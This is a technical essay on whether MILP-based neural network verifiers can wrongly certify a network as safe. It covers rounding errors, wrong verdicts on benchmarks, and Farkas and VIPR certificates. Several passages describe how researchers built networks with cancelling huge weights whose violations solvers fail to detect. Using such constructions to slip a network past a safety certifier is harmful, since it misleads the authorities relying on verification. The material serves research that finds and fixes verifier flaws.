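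A solver's verdict can change from one calculation to the next. An old CPLEX manual page, *Macro CPX_STAT_CONFLICT_ABORT_CONTRADICTION*, defines a status code for runs in which the conflict refiner reaches contradictory conclusions about the same constraints because of numeric problems. In a forum thread, *Infeasible problem Conflict refiner doesn't work* (2011), a CPLEX user quotes an error message in which conflict detection "could not reproduce previously found infeasibility".

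A verifier can avoid these limits by doing the branching itself and requesting a Farkas vector for the LP at each leaf, which is roughly how proof-producing verifiers work. If it instead hands the whole MILP to Gurobi or CPLEX, it gets back a status code.

### Only one side of a bound can be checked

The same asymmetry appears when the verifier optimises rather than only searching for a violation. The incumbent contains an input, so a checker can run the network on it, but the dual bound is a claim about all feasible points. For a linear program, the user can confirm that a solution is optimal by checking the primal constraints, the dual constraints and complementary slackness. For a MILP, according to an older Gurobi manual, there is "no simple method available to check the optimality of the result".

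Suppose a verifier reports a minimum margin of 0.3 between the score of the right label and that of its closest rival. The incumbent is an image with this margin, and running the network on it confirms that the true minimum is at most 0.3. But robustness requires the minimum to be above zero, and only the dual bound supports that. The same problem arises with the minimum adversarial distance, the smallest change to an image that gives it a wrong label. An adversarial example at a distance of 0.12 proves that the minimum is at most 0.12, but the claim that no closer one exists remains unchecked. In both cases, a user needs a lower bound on robustness, and the check provides only an upper bound.

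The toy network with the faulty bound u = 0.8 shows how a wrong answer can look convincing. If the solver maximises y1 + y2, it finds x = 0.8 with an output of 0.8, proves that its MILP allows nothing higher, and stops with no gap between the incumbent and the dual bound. The incumbent passes every check because N(0.8) is 0.8, but the network's true maximum is 1.

Jia and Rinard based a further search on the minimum margin that MIPVerify reported, starting 3 × 10⁻⁶ on either side of it to allow for numerical error in the verifier.

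### How a solver arrives at a false "infeasible"

Feasibility tolerances only let a solver accept extra points, so they cannot by themselves make it reject a problem that has a solution. When a solver wrongly reports infeasibility, the error comes from its other calculations.

One source of error is the bounds l and u. When an LP solver maximises a neuron's input z, it stops once no variable appears to improve the result by more than the dual tolerance of 10⁻⁶ per unit of change. If some variable could still move by 1,000 units, the true maximum may be 10⁻³ higher than the reported one. A verifier that uses the reported value as u, with no safety margin, then excludes values of z that the network can produce. Feasibility tolerances may absorb an error of 10⁻⁹ in a bound, but not one of 10⁻³, and later layers can multiply the error by their weights.

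Rounding to whole numbers can turn a small error into a large one. Solvers often derive a limit for an integer variable and then round it down, because an integer that is at most 3.7 is at most 3. If the correct limit for a neuron's binary variable is a ≤ 1 but earlier rounding errors make it a ≤ 0.9999, rounding down gives a ≤ 0, which excludes every input that activates the neuron. Solvers guard against this by leaving a small slack before they round, so only an error larger than the slack does harm. Cuts often involve the same kind of rounding, applied to combinations of many constraints.

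Ill-conditioned equations can also lead the solver to reject a point that satisfies all the constraints in exact arithmetic. The condition number measures how strongly the equations magnify errors. At a condition number of 10¹², rounding alone can produce apparent violations of around 10⁻⁶, the usual tolerance.

Finally, the solver may accept a contradiction that does not quite hold. To show that an LP is infeasible, it combines the constraints so that all the variables cancel and something impossible remains, such as 0 ≤ −1. In floating point, the variables may not cancel completely. Suppose that the true combination leaves a coefficient of 10⁻⁹ on a variable v that can take any value from 0 to 10⁴:

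```
The true combination:                  −10⁻⁹ · v ≤ −10⁻⁶
With the leftover treated as zero:             0 ≤ −10⁻⁶     impossible
With v = 10⁴:                              −10⁻⁵ ≤ −10⁻⁶     true
```

The claimed contradiction is only 10⁻⁶, but the leftover term can supply 10⁻⁵, ten times the amount needed to remove it. The combined inequality only requires v to be at least 1,000, so it proves nothing. Gurobi's formula for FarkasProof sets v to its most favourable value and gives 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁵ = −9 × 10⁻⁶, but a valid certificate needs a positive number.

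If v could not exceed 100, the leftover term could contribute at most 10⁻⁷, and the contradiction would still hold. So whether the proof is valid depends on the upper bound of v, which in a network is often one of the values u that the verifier computed earlier.

The size of the contradiction alone doesn't show whether it holds, because scaling up the multipliers makes it larger. Multiplying them all by 1,000 increases the contradiction to 10⁻³, but it also increases the leftover coefficient to 10⁻⁶, so v = 10⁴ still removes the contradiction.

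A leftover of this size can be easy to miss. When two coefficients of around 10⁷ cancel in double precision, the result can be off by about 10⁻⁹. The solver may compute exactly zero where the true value is 10⁻⁹, and a checker that also uses floating point may make the same error.

Gokavarapu defines a check in exact fractions that rejects a Farkas vector unless every coefficient cancels exactly. Variable bounds count as constraints in this check, so the proof has to cancel the leftover term by adding 10⁻⁹ times the constraint v ≤ 10⁴. The result is 0 ≤ 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is true, so it is not a contradiction. The rejection does not show that the LP is feasible, since other multipliers might still prove it infeasible.

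### Why a second run is weaker evidence

Without a certificate, the obvious way to test a safe verdict is to solve the problem again with other settings or another solver, which can reveal errors. Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance* compares versions of the solver on a test set of 9,391 MILPs, from which the company discarded 1,044, or 11%, "due to inconsistent answers". It also discarded 285 of 3,028 linear programs for this reason. The comparison goes back to version 1.1 and does not give the causes, so these figures are not error rates for the current version. They do show that runs of one company's software can disagree.

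When two runs disagree, at least one answer may be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. There may not even be a fault, since a model close to the boundary of feasibility can get either answer. For such models, Gurobi's *Models at the edge of infeasibility* advises tightening the feasibility tolerance and trying again, which in many cases gives a consistent answer of "infeasible" but still no proof of it.

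Agreement between two runs is harder to interpret because the runs are not independent. A second solver usually receives the same MILP, with the same values of l and u, so it inherits any invalid bound. It probably also uses double precision, similar presolve steps and the same family of algorithms. If each run gave a false "infeasible" once in a thousand problems, both would be wrong only once in a million if their errors were independent, but that figure can't be assumed here.

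Zombori and colleagues built networks to exploit rounding errors, and three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK, all wrongly returned "infeasible". In a disguised version of the attack, with its key constant at the smallest setting, all three were wrong on 92% to 99% of the networks, depending on the other settings, so comparing their answers would have exposed the error in at most 8% of cases. The percentages do not carry over to ordinary networks, because these were designed to cause a shared failure, but separately developed solvers can fail together.

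Some solvers already run a problem several times without comparing the results to check the answer. Gurobi can solve a MILP in parallel with different settings, but it stops as soon as the first run finishes, so there is no second result to compare.

A second run is more informative the less it shares with the first. It can compute l and u by another method, or use a verifier that doesn't translate the network into a MILP. Even then, it can't catch an error that both runs make, and it has to repeat the whole search. A certificate check can catch a false step whatever caused it, even one that every available solver would make.

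## Which wrong "safe" verdicts have been demonstrated?

To show that a "safe" verdict is wrong, someone has to produce an input that violates the property. If two verifiers give opposite verdicts, one must have supplied a counterexample, and *DelBugV* (2023), a paper on debugging verifiers, describes running the network on it to see which verifier is wrong. This doesn't work if every verifier returns "safe" or if only one finishes. Most of the known cases therefore come from researchers who already knew of a violating input or knew where to look for one.

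### A violation lost in a sum

Zombori and colleagues designed a small network that has one input between 0 and 1 and a violation by construction. The violation depends on the sum of a very large positive number, its negative and 1. In exact arithmetic the sum is 1, but in double precision, adding 1 to a number as large as 2⁵⁴ can leave that number unchanged, which makes the sum 0.

The researchers drew 500 random values for a slope in the network and combined each with 17 values of the large weight, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. For each of these 8,500 combinations, they used MIPVerify to check whether any input in the range gets a different label from the input 0.75. Such an input always exists, but Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK returned "infeasible", meaning that there is none, in every case. The tests used Gurobi 9.0.2, which is several versions old, so the current version might handle these networks differently.

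These verdicts are wrong about the exact network, so rounding in the deployed network can't explain them. The deployed network also violates the property if it runs in double precision and adds the 1 last. Whoever runs the network can choose that order of addition, because the verifier examines only the structure and the weights. The order inside the solver is harder to control because it depends on many methods that are often proprietary.

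The errors were also large. Rounding removed a 1 from an output that only ranges from 0 to 1. On a classifier of handwritten digits that the researchers had modified on the same principle, MIPVerify with Gurobi reported that 4.38% of the test images had an adversarial example within the allowed distance, when the true figure was 100%. One ordinary attack program found adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images, and another for more than 90%. Both programs missed the hidden violations in a further version of the network.

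Very small random changes to the weights exposed most of the violations. Such changes stop the two large numbers from cancelling exactly. A relative change of 10⁻⁹ leaves a remainder in the millions, so losing the 1 no longer matters. In about half of the changed networks, the remainder has the wrong sign and the hidden behaviour disappears. The researchers tested digit classifiers that kept the hidden behaviour, and MIPVerify found the violation for 98.3% of the test images with changes of 10⁻⁹, 91.03% with 10⁻⁶ and 75.85% with 10⁻³. They suggest repeating the test with new random changes, or approving the changed network instead of the original.

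The researchers also tried the modified classifier on other verifiers, in tests that they call preliminary. RefinePoly, which combines a bounding method with MILP, wrongly declared 33 of 980 images safe and reached no verdict on the others. Nnenum, a geometric method, was wrong on 180 of 980. Neurify was wrong on all 1,000 images in its test, but the researchers saw infinite and undefined values among its bounds, so a bug may be the cause. ReluVal, which computes with intervals and rounds them outwards, gave the right answer on the small network in every setting they tried, but it could not process the larger one.

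### Contradictions near the decision boundary

Jia and Rinard used a standard method for making networks robust to train two small, ordinary classifiers, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs. MIPVerify with Gurobi then reported robustness for 94.63% of the digit images and 44.73% of the photographs.

Jia and Rinard built their test inputs from 32 images per dataset that MIPVerify had declared robust. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier only just called it robust, then searched the allowed variants for one that the network mislabelled. They did this separately for each of their five implementations of convolution, 320 cases in all, and found a mislabelled variant in 82 of them.

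| Implementation | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics chip, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics chip, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics chip, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 |

Each of these 82 images refutes a "safe" verdict about a deployed network, but may not refute the verdict about the exact network. The solver may have miscalculated the smallest lead of the right label over the other labels, or it may have correctly calculated a tiny lead that rounding in the deployed network then reversed.

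The table suggests that rounding in the deployed network plays a large part in the contradictions. All five implementations use the same weights and start from the same verdicts, so the differences between the rows must come from how each one rounds or from chance in the search. Winograd convolution, which has the largest rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82 contradictions.

The search failed in 238 cases, but the verdicts in those cases could still be wrong. Jia and Rinard attribute these failures partly to solver timeouts, which left some searches starting too far from the boundary. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the right label initially led by less than 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ or was already behind. The largest lead it overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, while some searches started from leads as large as 3.7.

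CROWN, a less precise verifier that bounds the output without splitting the problem into cases, did better on these images. It confirmed robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the adjusted ones, while MIPVerify declared all of them robust. The slack in CROWN's loose bounds can cover small rounding errors but is not guaranteed to. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network on which all five implementations contradicted CROWN's "safe" verdict. They therefore warn against verifying a network for a distance of 0.1 and then claiming robustness for 0.09999, because the difference may not absorb the error.

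### Errors that nobody set out to cause

Jia and Rinard also cite earlier reports that MIPVerify and Reluplex, an early complete verifier that is not MILP-based, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks. The Reluplex errors were wrong "unsafe" verdicts. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced ReluVal, reports that rounding led Reluplex to return adversarial examples for two ACAS Xu networks that have none. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced Neurify, attributes false counterexamples on two safe networks to a rounding bug.

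Jia and Rinard mention NaN results from MIPVerify on pruned networks, which have had some of their connections or neurons removed. NaN ("not a number") is what a computer returns for an undefined operation such as 0/0. A user who gets a NaN can see that something has gone wrong and would not mistake it for a proof of safety.

None of these details describes a wrong "safe" verdict. But a wrong "safe" verdict looks exactly like a correct one, so early users would probably have noticed mostly false alarms and crashes even if wrong "safe" verdicts had been just as common.

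At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers (image networks built from the same components as language models) as safe. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this result was later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. No participant had found a counterexample to any of these properties, so no contradictory answer exposed the error at the time.

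### Tests with known answers

Two benchmarks have correct answers that are known in advance. One of them, SAT ReLU, was proposed by Edoardo Manino and consists of 100 random logical formulas, each translated into a ReLU network. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable, and 50 of the formulas are. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

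Ladner and colleagues report that four of the 13 tools at VNN-COMP 2026 solved all 100 instances: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright. All four can call Gurobi for part of their work. PyRAT made no errors but left 11 instances unsolved. The organisers penalised CORA once, SuperSimple 14 times and Agate 42 times.

These penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong "safe" verdicts, so their totals don't show how many "safe" verdicts were wrong. The bug in Agate's counterexample code probably explains most of its 42 penalties. CORA gave the right answer on all 50 formulas that cannot be true, so its penalty was for a formula that can be true. It either reported that formula as safe or supplied a counterexample that failed the check.

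A perfect score on SAT ReLU is only weak evidence for a tool's other "safe" verdicts. A tool can wrongly answer "safe" only on the 50 satisfiable formulas, and ten of the 13 tools found valid counterexamples for at least 49 of them. Many verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it succeeds, they don't need to run the part of the program that proves safety. Translating a formula also requires only small whole numbers as weights, which are unlikely to cause floating-point errors.

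Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to get past the attack stage. They trained 26 small networks to mislabel chosen inputs while resisting attacks on all other inputs nearby. They then ran strong attacks on the networks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples these attacks missed. This left 206 planted counterexamples, and a "safe" verdict on any of them is wrong.

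α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou each had 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each ran with two ways of splitting the problem, and the table shows the worse result.

| Networks | Planted counterexamples | Wrong "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 plain ReLU networks | 137 | None |
| 4 ReLU networks with average pooling | 20 | α,β-CROWN 10, NeuralSAT 10 |
| 2 networks with the tanh function | 18 | Marabou (2023 version) 10 |
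| 2 networks with the sigmoid function | 11 | None |
| 2 vision transformers | 20 | Marabou (2023 version) 19 |

The absence of wrong "safe" verdicts on plain ReLU networks is the most relevant result for MILP verifiers, which mainly handle such networks. But the verifiers rarely reached any verdict on these instances, so they had few chances to give a wrong one. Even in its best result on one of these network types, a verifier found only a quarter of the planted counterexamples and timed out on the rest.

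Ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain the errors in the other rows. The planted counterexamples are hard to find because they lie close to the decision boundary. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the counterexamples to the nearest correctly labelled input in two networks, and it averaged 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ in one and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ in the other. But both averages are more than a thousand times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1.

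VNN-COMP has since adopted a version of SoundnessBench. In 2025 every instance had a counterexample, so any "safe" verdict probably pointed to a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The 2026 edition seems to include some properties that hold, since five tools each received credit for reporting 14 of the 60 instances as safe. Verifiers have also become better at finding the planted counterexamples, with α,β-CROWN finding 45 and Vibecheck 39. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN once and NeuralSAT eight times, but the published scores again do not separate wrong "safe" verdicts from failed counterexamples.

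### Rounding errors and program bugs

Zhou and colleagues traced the average-pooling errors to a programming bug. An average-pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its mean. The network's designer sets the size of the block and the distance it moves between one mean and the next. The library auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, assumed that these two numbers were equal and produced invalid bounds without warning when they differed. Exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the program was calculating the wrong thing. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

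α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate tools from different universities, but they gave the same wrong verdicts because they shared a library.

The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspected a bug in how it interacts with Gurobi's engine for quadratic programs (optimisation problems with squared terms). Without a diagnosis, these cases aren't evidence for or against rounding errors in the solver.

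The two kinds of error need different remedies. A solver with exact arithmetic would have kept the 1 that Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK lost, but it would still have accepted the invalid pooling bounds. Slightly changing the weights can disrupt a delicate cancellation, but it doesn't fix a bug in the code.

### How far the cases carry over to ordinary networks

These cases are arguably contrived, since ordinary networks don't have weights of 10¹⁶ and users rarely ask about images whose verdict depends on the seventh decimal place.

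The reply is somewhat persuasive for people who verify networks they have trained themselves. Zombori and colleagues also made small changes to the weights of the unmodified digit classifier. With relative changes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same on every test image. With 10⁻³, the share of images with an adversarial example went from 4.38% to 4.37%. If many of the original verdicts had depended on delicate cancellations, more of them would probably have changed. But this was a single network, and a stable verdict can still be wrong, since a program bug may produce the same error every time.

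Contradictions like those Jia and Rinard found should also be rare on unadjusted images. The largest lead their search overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the smallest leads of different images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one image in 3,000 would fall below that figure. The even spread is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured the actual spread here. Jia and Rinard point out that a network's designer can scale its scores arbitrarily, which would make the calculation meaningless.

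The reply fails if whoever supplies the network or its inputs has a reason to deceive. Zombori and colleagues consider an authority that certifies networks submitted by others. A verifier that works only on networks that nobody has manipulated would give such an authority little protection.

The average-pooling bug could also have affected ordinary networks, because it could have made the bounds invalid for any network with an average-pooling layer whose block size differs from its step, which is a normal design choice. The planted counterexamples were artificial, but they revealed the error and did not cause it.

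None of these studies shows how often "safe" verdicts on ordinary networks are wrong. Jia and Rinard's search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, or about 26%, but it used images chosen for being close to the boundary. The 8,500 combinations that Zombori and colleagues tested all come from a design meant to fail.

Even a perfect record on the 50 satisfiable SAT ReLU formulas doesn't rule out an error rate of several per cent. A verifier that wrongly returns "safe" on 6% of problems that have a counterexample would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 50 independent problems of this kind, because 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The formulas also don't resemble ordinary networks, so the record is even weaker evidence about the error rate on those.

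Measuring how often "safe" verdicts are wrong would require a random sample of such verdicts on ordinary networks and a way to check each one. Searching for counterexamples can only give a lower bound on the rate. Checking a certificate for each verdict would confirm those whose proofs hold, but would not show whether the others are correct.

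## What would make a claim of infeasibility checkable?

A safe verdict becomes checkable when the verifier supplies a proof that no point satisfies the constraints. For a single linear program, the proof is a list of multipliers, which a checker can verify by multiplying and adding. A MILP search needs such a list for every leaf of the search tree, along with a justification for every other step that excluded possible solutions.

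### Farkas' lemma for bounded variables

Consider an LP with constraints Av ≤ b, in which each variable vⱼ lies between a lower limit Lⱼ and an upper limit Uⱼ. Choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint, multiply the constraints by these numbers and add them up. The result is a single inequality, c·v ≤ d, where c = λᵀA and d = λᵀb. Within the variables' ranges, the left-hand side has a smallest possible value m, which comes from setting vⱼ to Lⱼ where cⱼ is positive and to Uⱼ where cⱼ is negative:

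```
m = (sum of cⱼ·Lⱼ over all cⱼ > 0) + (sum of cⱼ·Uⱼ over all cⱼ < 0)
```

Farkas' lemma states that the LP is infeasible if and only if some choice of multipliers gives m > d.

To prove the "if" half, suppose that m > d and that some v satisfies every constraint and lies within every range. Inequalities stay true when they are multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together, so c·v ≤ d. But v lies within the ranges, so c·v ≥ m > d. This is a contradiction, so no such v exists.

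A checker relies only on this half. The other half, which is harder to prove, guarantees that every infeasible LP has such a certificate. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, note that if all the numbers in the problem are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too, so a certificate never has to contain a rounded number. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Gurobi returns the difference m − d as FarkasProof but computes it in floating point, so a checker must recompute it.

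For the toy property N(x) < 1.1, the certificate gives a multiplier of ½ to each of the four upper constraints on y1 and y2:

```
½ × ( y1 ≤ a1 )
½ × ( y1 ≤ x + 1 − a1 )
½ × ( y2 ≤ a2 )
½ × ( y2 ≤ −x + 1 − a2 )
------------------------
      y1 + y2 ≤ 1
```

On the right, a1, a2 and x all cancel. The negated property requires y1 + y2 ≥ 1.1, and adding it with a multiplier of 1 gives 1.1 ≤ 1. The proof doesn't require a1 and a2 to be whole numbers, so it shows that the relaxation is infeasible too.

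### Rigorous bounds from rough multipliers

Floating-point solvers usually return multipliers that are slightly off. To exaggerate the effect, suppose that the solver returns 0.4999 instead of ½ for the second constraint, y1 ≤ x + 1 − a1. Some variables no longer cancel, and the sum becomes

```
y1 + y2 ≤ 0.9999 + 0.0001·y1 + 0.0001·a1 − 0.0001·x
```

Since y1 ≤ 1, a1 ≤ 1 and x ≥ −1, each of the three leftover terms adds at most 0.0001, so y1 + y2 ≤ 1.0002. This bound is slightly weaker than the previous one, but it holds exactly and still contradicts an output of at least 1.1.

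The same proof also passes Gokavarapu's strict check if the certificate lists the three range limits as constraints, with a multiplier of 0.0001 each.

An error of δ in that multiplier raises the bound to 1 + 2δ. To prove N(x) < 1 + 10⁻⁷ this way, the solver would need a multiplier accurate to within 5 × 10⁻⁸. A certificate with inexact multipliers can therefore fail to prove a true property that holds by a small margin, but it can never prove a false one.

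Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, turned this repair into a general method for MILP solvers. The abstract of the preprint, *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* (2002), says that floating-point solvers can go wrong even when all coefficients and solution values are small integers. It also says that quick extra steps before and after each LP can guarantee that no solution is lost, provided that every variable has rigorous bounds of reasonable size. Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, prove that under this repair each leftover coefficient weakens the bound by its size times the relevant limit of its variable.

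The repair can use directed rounding instead of exact arithmetic. In directed rounding, the program sets the processor to round every result up or every result down. If it always rounds in the direction that weakens the bound, the final bound is certain to be valid. On the toy network, rounding the leftovers up from 0.0001 to 0.00011 would give a bound of 1.00023, still far below 1.1.

Network encodings suit this method well because every variable is bounded. The inputs come from a bounded set, each neuron's input lies between l and u, its output between 0 and u, and the binaries between 0 and 1. Many other MILPs have unbounded variables, and a leftover coefficient on one of these can make the repaired bound infinite. Steffy and Wolter found at least one such variable in 31 of their 59 test problems. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions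 for mixed-integer programming*, measured the effect on relatively easy problems. Floating-point methods confirmed 93.76% of the leaves overall, but only 65.18% on the problems with unbounded variables.

The ranges still have to be tight. With 10,000 leftover coefficients of 10⁻⁹ on variables no larger than 10, the bound weakens by at most 10⁻⁴. If loose interval arithmetic limits those variables only to 10,000, the bound could weaken by as much as 0.1, which might be more than the property's margin.

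The formula is also easy to get wrong. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds*, found sign errors in Neumaier and Shcherbina's published formulas. More than 30 works had cited the paper without reporting these errors, and Guilbeau and colleagues noticed them only because their own software produced contradictions. On a small test problem with a true minimum of −18,000, the published scheme gave a lower bound of about −3,023, which is above the minimum and therefore false. The corrected scheme gave about −18,963. A checker that multiplies out the constraints from scratch would have caught this mistake, but exact arithmetic would not.

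### From one linear program to a whole search

If the first relaxation is feasible, the solver has to branch, and a certificate has to justify every step that can remove solutions. It must include a complete case split, a Farkas vector or a bound for each leaf, and a proof of every cut and every tightened bound.

A proof of infeasibility does not have to justify the solver's choice of which binary variable to split on. Hoen and Gleixner point out that any sequence of branching decisions gives a correct search. The solver can therefore use fast floating-point estimates to decide where to branch without weakening the proof.

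One leaf wrongly declared infeasible is enough to make the verdict wrong. Hoen and Gleixner ran SCIP, an open-source MILP solver, as a plain branch-and-bound program and tested its decision at every leaf. On a problem they abbreviate as AIM-200, SCIP processed 7,414 leaves and wrongly declared one infeasible. It reported that the whole problem was infeasible, although the problem has a solution with the optimal value 200. After the researchers reordered the variables and constraints, SCIP made the same kind of error at one of 9,534 leaves and again gave the wrong answer.

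In one run over each test set, the researchers found such errors at only about 0.0002% of 20 million leaves on the easy problems and 0.005% of 8.4 million leaves on problems chosen to be numerically difficult. These percentages don't carry over to neural networks, which the researchers did not study, or to solvers that also use presolve and cuts. But they suggest that certifying most leaves after the search would take little computation. Hoen and Gleixner propose checking a fast solver's leaves in this way and passing the few that fail to an exact solver.

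### A small VIPR certificate

Cheung and colleagues designed VIPR, a certificate format for MILP results. It turns the search tree into a numbered list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. A checker reads the list from top to bottom and does not need to know how the solver works. The format has four main rules:

- **Combine:** add up earlier constraints with suitable multipliers.
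- **Round:** if an inequality involves only whole-number variables with whole-number coefficients, round its limit to the next whole number in the valid direction.
- **Assume:** introduce a case, such as a1 ≤ 0.
- **Unsplit:** if a statement holds under both a1 ≤ 0 and a1 ≥ 1, drop the two assumptions.

A variant of the toy problem requires a tree with two leaves. Restrict x to [−0.7, 0.7], where the true maximum of N is 0.7, but keep the old bounds l = −1 and u = 1 in the encoding. These bounds are still valid, though looser than they need to be. The relaxation allows an output of 1 at x = 0, so it can't prove that N(x) < 0.9. The solver has to split on a1. With every constraint written as "at most", a VIPR-style certificate for this search looks like this:

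```
Given (a1 and a2 are whole numbers)
C1:    y1 − a1      ≤ 0
C2:    y1 + a1 − x  ≤ 1
C3:    y2 − a2      ≤ 0
C4:    y2 + a2 + x  ≤ 1
C5:   −y1 − y2      ≤ −0.9      (the negated property)
B1:    x            ≤ 0.7
B2:   −x            ≤ 0.7

Derived               Reason                              Relies on
A1:    a1 ≤ 0         assume                              A1
D1:    0 ≤ −0.05      C1 + A1 + ½C3 + ½C4 + C5 + ½B2      A1
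A2:   −a1 ≤ −1        assume                              A2
D2:    0 ≤ −0.05      C2 + A2 + ½C3 + ½C4 + C5 + ½B1      A2
D3:    0 ≤ −0.05      unsplit D1 and D2 on A1 and A2      nothing
```

D1 and D2 are the Farkas proofs for the two leaves. In D1, all the variables cancel and the right-hand sides sum to 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.35 = −0.05. D3 is the only line that uses the requirement that a1 be a whole number, which means that either a1 ≤ 0 or a1 ≥ 1. If the solver had skipped the case a1 = 1, the list would end at D1, which still relies on an assumption, so the checker would reject the certificate.

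The rules for assuming and unsplitting can also prove cuts. Leaving C5 out of both sums gives y1 + y2 ≤ 0.85 in each case, so unsplitting proves that inequality for the whole problem. This valid cut removes the fractional solutions with an output between 0.85 and 1. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) calls a method for generating cuts safe if every inequality it produces is certain to hold for all solutions in exact arithmetic.

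The rounding rule could turn a1 ≤ 0.9999 into a1 ≤ 0, but only after earlier lines have proved a1 ≤ 0.9999 exactly. If the correct limit was 1 and a solver got 0.9999 through a rounding error, no valid line could prove a1 ≤ 0.9999, and the certificate would fail.

### The size of certificates and trust in the checker

Cheung and colleagues added VIPR output to an exact version of SCIP and tested it on 107 problems, with a limit of one hour and 10 gigabytes per certificate. The table shows averages (shifted geometric means) for the problems that SCIP solved both with and without certificates.

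| Test set | Problems | Solving without a certificate | Solving with a certificate | Checking | Size after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39 | 23.2 s | 48.0 s | 11.5 s | 34 MB |
| Numerically difficult | 13 | 22.9 s | 40.7 s | 5.3 s | 15 MB |

Checking was several times faster than solving. Trimming, which deletes derived lines that the final contradiction does not use, reduced one file from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes in an extreme case. But 17 runs, including that one, never finished because their files reached the size limit. Much of the extra solving time came from restricting the solver to bounding methods that could write certificates. On the easy problems, reading and writing files took about 7% of the time.

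Certificates for networks could be much larger. Gokavarapu proves that an infeasible LP with d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. For an encoding with 2,000 variables and a search with a million leaves, that bound still allows two billion multipliers, or 40 gigabytes at 20 bytes each. In this illustrative case, a certificate that is easy to check line by line could still be difficult to store and read.

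With a certificate, the user has to trust the checker instead of the solver. VIPR's rules are simple enough for others to write independent checkers. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) gives a formal definition of a valid VIPR certificate and translates the check into a problem for a different kind of solver, which handles logical formulas with arithmetic. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) lists an ordinary C++ checker and another whose developers proved it correct with the proof assistant HOL4.

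*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes verified checkers that AI agents built for several untrusted solvers. For the logic solver z3, the researchers added certificates with Farkas steps, which give each inequality one fraction as its multiplier, and a separate rule for rounding integer bounds. If z3 cannot yet justify a step, it writes an explicit "hole", and the checker rejects any certificate that contains one.

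*The Refutation Gap* (2026) describes the certification of optimisation results as a solved problem, citing VIPR and a toolchain with a verified checker for pseudo-Boolean problems, in which every variable is 0 or 1. Proof formats and checkers do seem to exist, but the pseudo-Boolean tools do not directly fit a network encoding, which has continuous variables, and VIPR needs a solver that can produce the proof.

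### Exact solving in SCIP

SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, is the first regular version of SCIP in which users can solve MILPs exactly and write VIPR certificates. Its exact mode uses no tolerances. Running every calculation in fractions would be slow, so it combines three kinds of arithmetic:

1. **Ordinary floating point** for steps that can't make the answer wrong, such as choosing where to branch or guessing a solution for a later check.
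2. **Floating point with directed rounding** for most bounds, for cuts and for constraint propagation, which derives tighter limits on variables from the constraints.
3. **Exact fractions** for reading the problem, for presolve and for LPs in which the faster methods fail or the result is close.

For each case in the search, SCIP first solves the LP relaxation in floating point, then repairs the multipliers to get a safe bound. It can repair them with Neumaier and Shcherbina's method or with Steffy and Wolter's project-and-shift, which does not need variable bounds. Project-and-shift adjusts the rough multipliers until all the equations hold, then moves them towards a set of valid multipliers that the solver computed at the start, just far enough to remove any negative values. Of Steffy and Wolter's 59 problems, 57 met its conditions, while only 28 had the full set of variable bounds. If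 the repairs fail, SCIP solves the LP exactly. It also does so at certain depths of the tree, when the bound is close to the cutoff, when the solution is nearly integral, and when every integer variable has a fixed value.

Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with ordinary SCIP on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of optimisation problems, with a two-hour limit per run. The results come from Eifler's dissertation, *Algorithms and Certificates for Exact Mixed Integer Programming*.

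| SCIP mode | Solved | Slowdown of exact mode, where at least one mode succeeded | Slowdown of exact mode, where all modes succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | – | – |
| Floating point, only with features that exact mode supports | 235 | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 10.8 times | 6.8 times |

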